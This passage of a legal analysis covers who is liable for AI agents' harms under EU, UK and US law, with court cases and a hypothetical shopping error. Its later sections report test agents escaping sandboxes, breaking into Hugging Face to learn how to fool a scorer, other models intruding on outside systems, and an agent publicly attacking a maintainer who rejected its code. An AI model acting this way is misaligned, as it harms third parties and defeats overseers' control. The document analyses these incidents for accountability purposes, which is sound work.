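Schnurr's hospital example shows how the third can happen. One AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores that mean something slightly different and may miss patients whose condition is getting worse. The first vendor improved its product and the second changed nothing, so there may be no substantial modification of either system.

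Reed and colleagues also see a perverse incentive to monitor AI less, because a company that monitors closely collects evidence of problems it must then fix, while one that barely looks can claim not to have known. Article 26 helps by making monitoring compulsory, but a company can satisfy a loosely worded duty with little monitoring.

The Act's defenders can argue that it already deals with this problem, because it imposes information duties at every link in the chain. The developer must inform the software firm, which must give the shop usable instructions, and the shop must report risks back to the firm. Article 25 also moves the provider's duties to whoever takes control of the system's purpose. Much of the criticism predates the amendments, which strengthened these rules. Reed and colleagues last checked their online sources on 22 July 2026, two days before the EU published the amendments.

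This addresses the first of the three reasons well, because a supplier that withholds a known failure mode now risks a fine. It only partly addresses the other two. Access for testing may help a new provider discover something nobody knew, but a developer can't warn about a combination it has never seen. Reed and colleagues give the example of a bank using the same model in Frankfurt and London. The developer can document general biases in the training data, but it probably can't predict how the risks will differ between the two cities.

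The duties also have gaps:

- The detailed list of help in Article 25(2) is for companies that become providers. A shop that remains a deployer gets the instructions, not the technical documentation.
- A provider owes no help under that paragraph if it has clearly said that its system must not become high-risk. Developers therefore have a reason to prohibit hiring in their terms even if they expect customers to do it.
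- Schnurr finds no direct duty on a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A developer with thousands of customers may not know that one of them needs its help.

Article 25(4) may fill part of the second gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access, and the amendments explicitly added suppliers of AI models. It has no exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk use. Before the final amendments, Schnurr asked whether a supplier excused under another paragraph could still owe help under this one. The amendments make that question more important for model developers but don't answer it.

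All of Article 25 is also in the postponed chapter, so for the hiring agent, neither the duty to help a new provider nor the fine for refusing will apply until December 2027.

Regulators' knowledge is also divided, because the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities would supervise the software firm and the shop. If the developer sold the hiring agent itself, the AI Office would supervise the developer for both the model and the agent, and a national authority would still supervise the shop. This resembles the split between federal and state government in American road law. A national authority that suspected a fault in the developer's agent could ask the AI Office to act, and the Office would have up to four months to say whether it would do so.

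**Official guidance on agents.** The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026, more than three months late. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that they cover only which systems are high-risk, with guidance on the duties to follow. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists other guidelines the Commission planned for 2026, including on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification. The office agent's provider and the shop most need answers on those two subjects.

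As of early 2026, Nannini and colleagues had found no AI Office guidance specifically about agents. Its help desk called its views on them "only preliminary", but said that the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities are particularly relevant to agents. It also said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be factors in deciding whether it poses systemic risk.

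The July amendments mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that show which technologies an outside assessor is qualified to check. The software firm assesses its own hiring agent, so the code does not affect the firm.

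## Who pays for AI harm: developer, deployer or user

A fine under the EU's AI Act goes to the state, so an applicant whom an AI hiring agent wrongly rejects has to claim compensation under some other law. After an ordinary car crash, the victim has two possible payers, the driver and the manufacturer. With AI there are at least three, the developer, the deployer and the user, and the developer has usually tried to settle by contract in advance which of them pays.

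### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Users must give clear instructions, set suitable limits and review the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions" and warn against relying on any of them without independent confirmation.

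These duties are like those of a driver supervising a Level 2 car. People use agents to avoid doing a task themselves, and a user who independently confirmed every step would redo much of the work. OpenAI's wording is more realistic, because it requires only oversight "appropriate to the task". But it gives users this duty even if they lack the time, information or skill to perform it.

Both companies also cap what they will pay. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals, limit its total liability to $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. Anthropic uses the same formula with six months' fees. For someone paying $20 a month, the caps are $240 and $120. Both provide the service "as is", so a user would also struggle to identify a promise the company had broken. Unless they opt out in time, OpenAI's users must take most disputes to individual arbitration or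 small claims court, which makes it harder to combine many small losses in one case.

Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer* surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that all four put the risk on the user. None expressly accepted a duty of loyalty like the one a human agent owes a client.

Business customers get more protection, because OpenAI promises to cover them, with several exceptions, if someone sues them over ChatGPT output that infringes copyright or other intellectual property rights. Its service terms contain no similar promise about an agent's bad purchase or false accusation. Developers can evidently accept risk when customers care enough about it, but the risk they have accepted so far is mostly for copyright.

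Some terms also include an indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's losses. Anthropic's consumer terms require individual users to cover the company's costs if a third party sues over what their agent did. Its business customers must cover only claims about data they supplied or uses that broke Anthropic's rules, according to the commercial terms quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. On paper, a person on a $20 plan therefore takes on a wider risk than a corporation. OpenAI's consumer terms require an indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

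Courts may not enforce all of these terms, which apply only as far as the law permits. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* mentions the doctrine of unconscionability, which lets a judge refuse to enforce a grossly one-sided term.

A contract binds the parties that agreed to it. Suppose a user's agent posts a false accusation about a neighbour's business, and the neighbour loses $50,000. The neighbour never accepted the developer's terms, so neither the liability cap nor the arbitration clause in those terms applies to the claim. The neighbour can sue the user, the developer or both, but needs a legal basis for each claim.

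If the developer has to pay the neighbour $50,000, it can try to recover the money from the user under an indemnity. A user with $5,000 in the bank can repay at most that amount, so the developer bears at least $45,000 of the loss. The neighbour keeps the right to sue, because the indemnity only changes how the developer and user split the loss.

### Negligence in the UK statement

An outsider usually claims in negligence. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final statement on how negligence applies to AI in English law. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes the taskforce as a group of judges, lawyers and industry specialists within LawtechUK, a government-backed initiative. The statement covers only unintentional harm. It doesn't bind any court, but courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier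 statements, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafting.

The taskforce starts from the point that an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot be liable. A claimant has to find a person or company that owed them a duty of care and whose carelessness caused foreseeable harm. For the online shop's refund agent, the taskforce's general conclusions would work out roughly like this:

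- The shop is likely to be liable if it used the agent carelessly.
- The software firm is also likely to be liable for carelessness, because it built a product for one narrow purpose and could foresee what would go wrong with refunds.
- The developer of the general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that it couldn't foresee or that others hadn't tested enough.

The last conclusion follows from ordinary negligence law. Awkwardly, it also means that the more purposes a model serves, the weaker the claim against its developer, even when the fault is in the training and only the developer can correct it.

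The taskforce also had to decide what happens when the agent's own choice comes between a company's carelessness and the harm. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains the comparison with a knife. A knife manufacturer isn't generally liable for a stabbing, because the attacker's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. Developers and deployers are likewise unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse of AI, unless the system was obviously dangerous and lacked safeguards, or they should have prevented the misuse and didn't.

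The taskforce thinks an AI agent's decision usually doesn't break the chain of causation, even though it resembles a human decision, which can. It says a developer "and/or" deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This helps victims, who might otherwise have nobody to sue. But "and/or" leaves room for the developer and deployer to dispute which of them is liable, or whether both are.

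*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* favoured making a company vicariously liable for its agent, but the taskforce concludes that English law doesn't do this, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by a legal person. The shop could be vicariously liable for an employee who carelessly told the agent to "clear today's refund requests". That claim fails if the employee and the shop both took reasonable care, even if the agent behaved very badly.

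Some organisations owe duties that they can't escape by delegating the work. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that a hospital trust in the National Health Service could be liable for a faulty AI diagnostic tool even if it took every reasonable step to protect the patient. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer, but the patient could claim without first establishing which company in the supply chain made the mistake.

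Opaque systems make causation harder to prove. A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, which is difficult if nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted. The taskforce says a court may sometimes ask instead whether the defendant "materially contributed" to the harm. That could help when several companies each made a mistake, but the claimant would still need some evidence of what those mistakes were.

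Strict liability would avoid much of this, but the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably doesn't treat software on its own as a product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing that. For now, if everyone was careful and the AI wasn't part of a physical product, the victim usually bears the loss.

### An airline's chatbot and a hiring tool

A deployer's liability is clearest when the AI speaks on the deployer's behalf. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused him the discount.

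In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page of the site against another.

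The decision is final, but it comes from a small claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. The UK taskforce reached much the same view, that a company that presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf will generally be liable for negligent misstatements. Neither requires the chatbot's developer to pay the customer. The airline could claim against its supplier if their contract allowed it.

*Mobley v. Workday* could let plaintiffs sue the software supplier directly. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. Workday answered that the employers made the hiring decisions.

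In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, allowed the main discrimination claims to proceed. American employment law covers an employer's "agents", and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday. She relied on the allegation that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just mechanically applying the employers' criteria. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

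"Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts for another, and the agent is Workday, not its software. An employer would usually remain liable too. If other courts accept the theory, it will matter most to vendors whose tools make choices, because a vendor that sold only a searchable database of CVs would have a much better defence.

### When software counts as a product

Product liability could be another way to hold the developer liable, but American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, especially when the harm comes from words.

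Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking with its chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of reliable age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

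Her ruling also let Garcia sue Google as a component maker, because it allegedly helped build the technology behind the app. A victim could use the same argument to sue a developer that supplies the model for another company's app. But the ruling decided only whether the case could continue. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle it, along with several similar cases, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

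The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older products. Liability is strict, but a claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link.

Three parts of the directive suit AI particularly well. The first covers changes after sale. A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that appeared later, but it can't use that defence if the defect was within its control and came from an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. Courts may also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Anyone else who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer, much as a deployer can become a provider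 under the AI Act.

The directive also helps claimants prove their case. If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can then try to disprove the presumption. In the driverless-taxi case, this could shift part of the burden of proof from an owner who can't afford a software expert to a company that employs hundreds.

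A manufacturer can't use contract terms to exclude or limit its liability under the directive, so a $100 cap would have no effect on these claims.

The directive is narrow in other ways. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or lost or corrupted data. It excludes property and data that people use only for work. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help the rejected job applicant. It generally applies to manufacturers and other suppliers of the product, not to a shop that merely uses an agent carelessly.

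In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled part of that gap by making it easier to get evidence and prove causation in negligence claims over AI, including claims against deployers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The separate laws of the 27 EU member states still govern those claims.

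In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a federal product liability bill for AI. It would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling a system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit liability, and would let states provide more protection.

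This division makes sense when the deployer has actively done something. It works less well when the deployer has taken too few precautions, for example when a shop gives a refund agent access to its bank account with no spending limit. The shop has not modified the system or deliberately misused it, so the victim would need a state negligence claim. The bill had not become law by early December 2026 and faces the same January deadline as the SELF DRIVE and FRONTIER Acts.

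### Who "accessed" Amazon?

Some legal claims depend on whose act it was rather than who was careless. The most important American ruling on such a claim involving AI agents is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided on 4 August 2026.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop for users inside their password-protected Amazon accounts. Amazon tried to block the Assistant, sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter, and then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

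In March the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's protected pages. She thought Amazon could refuse access even if its customers had agreed to the access. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), temporary stays prevented her order from ever taking effect.

The federal statute applies to someone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The appeals court therefore had to decide who had accessed Amazon's. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, sets out its reasoning, which considers three possibilities:

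1. Perplexity's own computers might have entered Amazon's. They hadn't. The browser on the user's computer loads the Amazon page, and the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.
2. Perplexity might have used the Assistant as a tool to enter. The court said that the user did this, with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to access by Perplexity.
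3. The Assistant might have entered in its own right. But the statute applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person".

The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applied because the statute's words define both a crime and a civil claim. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's systems, its users might have committed a crime by helping.

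The court was right to worry about turning shoppers into criminals, but its account of who acted depends heavily on how the data travels. The AI system was the operator, because the user chose only the goal and Perplexity's servers worked out where to click. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own data centre, the same request could lead to the same purchase through the same clicks. But Perplexity's computers would then be communicating directly with Amazon's, and the court's first step would lead to a different conclusion. Wilson Sonsini advises companies with AI agents to avoid such direct connections.

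The result also depends on how far the user directs the agent. The court noted that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). A user who asks for a pack of batteries clearly directs the visit to Amazon. The user's direction is less clear if they told an agent months ago to "keep the house stocked" and it has since opened accounts at shops they have never heard of. If a developer runs an agent for its own purposes, there is no outside user to take the developer's place. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reads the opinion as leaving room for a different result where an agent has more autonomy.

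The decision is also preliminary. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to win its claims under these two statutes, and it sent the case back to the trial judge. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, so the decision doesn't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

The ruling may help users less than it helps Perplexity. The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still control access through its terms with its own customers. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where that leaves users. If the user accessed the site, the user may also have broken its rules.

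### California's ban on blaming the AI

Perplexity succeeded by arguing that its users were responsible. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would probably conflict with this rule in a California court.

AB 316 removes an excuse but doesn't create a new claim. Someone suing over an agent's mistake must still prove everything that an ordinary claim requires, such as carelessness or a defect, causation and a loss that the law compensates. The defendant can still argue that:

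- it took reasonable care, or its product wasn't defective
- its conduct didn't cause the harm
- nobody could have foreseen the harm
- the user, the deployer or someone else was partly or wholly to blame

A developer is not allowed to argue that the agent acted by itself, but the agent's autonomy could still help it argue that the harm was unforeseeable. It may present evidence that nobody could have predicted such an unusual series of steps, and that evidence may be more convincing the more autonomous the agent is. Courts can limit this problem by asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, as the UK taskforce does. For example, anyone can foresee that a shopping agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing, even if nobody predicts exactly how it will happen.

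### Ten desks instead of one

Suppose Ana, who pays $20 a month for a shopping agent, asks it to buy one made-to-order desk for no more than $300. The agent misreads the order form and buys ten, for $3,000. The shop builds them all before she notices and won't take them back. Ana has paid $2,700 for nine desks she didn't want.

Her best option is probably to cancel the purchase. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 American states have adopted, generally lets software make binding contracts for people. But as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, a person may get out of the contract if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, and a company can't remove that right in its terms.

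Ana would face two difficulties. First, if the checkout page displayed "10 desks, $3,000" before the agent confirmed the order, the shop gave an opportunity to correct the mistake, even though Ana never saw the page. Second, the relevant provision concerns a person's error in dealing with someone else's automated system, so the shop could argue that it doesn't cover an error by the buyer's own agent.

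The shop's terms might decide the matter first. Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), for example, treat a purchase by an approved AI agent as the customer's own if it falls within the permissions the customer approved. Under such terms, Ana would have a good argument if she had set a $300 limit in those permissions. If she only typed the limit into a chat with the agent, the shop may never have known about it.

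Ana could ask her bank for a chargeback, which reverses a card payment. Mastercard tells merchants that the usual dispute process and chargeback rights also apply to purchases by agents. But that process works best when goods don't arrive or don't match the order, and Ana received exactly what her agent ordered.

She could instead claim that the payment was unauthorised. For debit cards, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits a customer's losses from unauthorised payments, but CBA, a trade group for American banks, says it is uncertain how such rules apply to agents. The Act generally doesn't protect people who hand their card to someone who then spends too much. If the agent counts as "someone", that exception probably defeats her claim. If it is only a tool, as in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the bank can say that Ana made the payment herself.

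**Claiming from someone else.** The other possible claims mostly lead to the developer.

| Route | Who might pay | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract with the developer | The developer, up to $240 with OpenAI's cap or $120 with Anthropic's | The terms make Ana responsible for the agent's actions, and the service comes "as is" |
| Negligence | The developer | Courts rarely compensate purely financial loss in negligence, and AB 316 doesn't change that |
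| Vicarious liability | The developer | The agent isn't a legal person, and no employee did anything wrong |
| The EU directive, if Ana lived there | The developer | The mistake injured nobody and damaged no property or data |
| The AI LEAD Act | The developer, if Ana proved a defect and a loss the bill covers | Congress hasn't passed it |
| The rule in *Moffatt* | The shop | It helps only if the shop's own chatbot gave wrong information, for example about returns |

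If Ana cancels the sale, the shop is left with nine desks, although it did nothing wrong. Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service* keep the merchant as the seller even when an AI service finds the customer, so a small shop can't easily pass the loss to Shopify. The shop never agreed to the cap in Ana's contract with the developer. But its loss, like hers, is purely financial, so its negligence claim would probably fail too.

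The loss therefore falls on Ana or the shop. Ana could set a spending limit, and the shop could phone before building ten identical desks, but neither can teach the agent to read order forms.

If the agent made 10,000 such mistakes in a year, they would cost buyers and shops $27 million. Even if every buyer won the full $240, the developer would pay only $2.4 million. A $5 million improvement that prevented them all would be well worth making, but liability alone wouldn't give the developer enough reason to make it. The developer might still pay for it to keep its customers, provided they heard about the desks before choosing an agent.

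## AI agents that act with no outside deployer or user

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No customer had given the agents a task, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the intrusion. OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user, because it had trained the models, run the agents and set the task.

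### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents had been getting around those restrictions since May.

| 2026 | The agents | The companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Exchange messages through an internal service and reach the internet | An OpenAI team notices some of this |
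| 26–27 June | Gain administrator access to the service | OpenAI investigates an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 4–7 July | Overload the service | OpenAI discovers the takeover, fixes the flaws it knows about and resumes testing |
| 8–13 July | Reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't notice the break-in |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion; OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
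| 19–21 July | Gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it tells Hugging Face and then the public |

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, and copied private code and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that they also used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

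Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company notified law enforcement while it still didn't know which model was behind the agents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned about a week after the breach that its own agents were responsible.

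Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety research groups, investigated the attack on Hugging Face independently (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which the agents assumed would also check how they had obtained the test's answers. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. OpenAI had first thought the agents were after the answers themselves. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

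OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

The independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents in training. The public evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, which matters most for a negligence claim, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

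Days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) explain in *AI Gone Rogue* that Anthropic found the incidents when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its own tests. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that left test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no connection. These models had no barrier to break through, and they may have treated real servers as part of the exercise because they had been told they were offline.

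An earlier case looked more like an escape. During safety testing, Anthropic's Mythos model gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have and emailed a researcher, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026).

### Rogue agents or missing safeguards?

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face intrusion as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The Alabama Attorney General (2026) called it an "AI lab leak". Cohen and colleagues quote some observers who called it "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI".

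These descriptions are compatible because they concern different decisions. Employees decided to run the test without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products, and to resume it two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service, but no employee chose Hugging Face as a target.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some safeguards, since a test can't measure how well a model hacks if a filter stops it from trying. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because software that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a security team doesn't lower the agent's score. OpenAI already used this kind of monitoring on many training runs, but not on these tests.

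OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI refined its monitoring knowing what had gone wrong. But OpenAI now requires this monitoring for tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, so it evidently thinks the tests still work with monitors running.

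### Who had a duty to prevent it?

Most of a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act begin when it puts a model or system on the market or into service. The Act excludes research, testing and development before then. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public when OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, so the Act's duty to report serious incidents might cover that model's smaller part in it. The duty would not cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage.

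California's SB 53 also covers internal use, but its duty to report incidents is narrower. A loss of control is reportable if it causes death or injury, which this one didn't. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls is also reportable, but only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test was designed to provoke hacking. California could reply that the test was designed to provoke attacks on practice targets, not on OpenAI's own controls.

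Most rules about AI use cover particular uses, such as hiring or companion chatbots, and security testing isn't among them. OpenAI could count as its own deployer under the EU's definition, but that adds few duties outside high-risk uses. OpenAI's contract terms require customers to oversee their agents, but this test involved no customer or supplier who could hold OpenAI to the same standard.

**Computer-crime law.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies whether or not a company has released its model. But Congress wrote it for human intruders, and it generally requires intentional access. One of its offences combines that with recklessly causing damage. Cohen and colleagues think a company might commit this offence if it gave a capable model a hacking task, disabled the safeguards and left a connection to outside networks. They offer two analogies:

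- In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. Robert Morris hadn't meant to cause damage and gave the program no further directions after releasing it.
- In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car owner alleged that a remote software update had damaged the car's electronics. The court found that the owner had adequately alleged intent, even though Porsche didn't mean to do any damage.

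The Morris and Porsche cases help answer the excuse that the machine did it, but they are less useful for proving intent to gain access. Morris wrote a program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche chose to send its update to the car, so both intended the access and caused the damage by mistake. OpenAI apparently didn't intend its agents to enter Hugging Face, and recklessness about damage can't replace intent to access.

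A prosecutor could look for an employee who knew that agents were inside another company's servers. Some staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, but that doesn't mean they knew about the servers. OpenAI says it found evidence of that only on 20 July, a week after the main intrusion. Courts treat willful blindness as knowledge, but only when someone believes a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. Fixing the known flaws and restarting the test looks more like carelessness than willful blindness.

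The clearest record of intent is in the agents' reasoning, where one described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" before it went ahead. The same statement from an employee would be damaging evidence. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. The judges in *Amazon v. Perplexity* could treat the user as the person who gained access, but this test had no user outside OpenAI.

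Under a June 2026 executive order, the attorney general must prioritise computer-crime cases involving AI. The order may lead to more prosecutions, but it can't change what prosecutors have to prove.

A negligence claim suits these facts better because it doesn't require intent. OpenAI controlled the test, and the events of May and June made another escape foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the route or the victim. OpenAI can answer that it had fixed the known flaws and that the agents found new ones. But it could have monitored the agents, or kept the test closed until someone understood the earlier escapes, without knowing what the next flaw would be.

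The difficulty is the type of loss, as it was for Ana. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion, rebuild servers and replace credentials, and a court may see those costs as purely financial, though Hugging Face might argue that the compromised servers count as damaged property. The federal computer-crime statute lets victims recover the cost of responding to an intrusion, but only if someone had the required intent. Hugging Face could therefore have good evidence of carelessness and still lack a complete claim under either law.

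**Vicarious liability.** If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to pass a company test, OpenAI might well have to pay. The same claim is harder to make for an AI agent because, as the UK taskforce pointed out, the agent isn't a legal person. Legislators could change this, and bills in New York and Rhode Island would make a company liable in some such cases.

OpenAI can be vicariously liable for its staff's carelessness, but each staff member may have acted reasonably on what they knew. One team saw the internet access in May, and the leaders who dealt with the July takeover didn't realise how important the agents' messages were. Hugging Face would probably do better to argue that OpenAI itself was negligent because it had no reliable way to pass on warnings.

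### Investigations and claims to December 2026

Several governments began investigations:

- On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, as Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.
- Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August.
- California opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.
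- The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported.
- Delaware served a subpoena on OpenAI a year after approving its for-profit restructuring, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke consumer protection law. That law is an awkward fit because the main victim was another company, not a customer who had bought an unsafe product. It might apply if OpenAI had misled customers about its safety practices.

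A coalition of states including Alabama also demanded that OpenAI stop these tests until it could show that it had them under control. The demand resembles the California DMV's order keeping Waymo off freeways, except that OpenAI had no permit for the states to restrict. OpenAI had already stopped the tests and shut down the main model involved. It also paused some training of other models, and it largely decides for itself when to resume.

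On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges unfair competition and violations of the state's computer-access law. LASST says the incident diverted its work and resources, a kind of injury that California's Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 unfair competition case. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

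AB 316 bars OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted autonomously, but LASST still has to support its allegation that employees or officers knew about the access or were willfully blind to it. LASST wants a court order rather than compensation. One part would stop OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, which wouldn't prevent a repeat if OpenAI again didn't know about the access. Another part would prohibit unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, which could affect how OpenAI runs its tests.

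Hugging Face has the most obvious losses but chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power and complete records of the agents' activity (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). By early December, no settlement had become public, nor had any ruling in the LASST case.

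### An agent with an anonymous owner

By contrast, someone outside the AI companies had set up the agent that submitted code to matplotlib in February 2026, but nobody could establish who.

The agent proposed a change to speed up the code of Matplotlib, a widely used charting tool. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project wanted a human who understood any code submitted to it. The agent then published its post attacking him. Shambaugh later wrote that someone claiming to run the agent had contacted him anonymously. This person called the agent a social experiment and described switching between several companies' models so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

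Open-source projects were already writing rules for AI-generated code. Six of their policies divide roughly in half:

| Project | Policy on AI-generated code |
| --- | --- |
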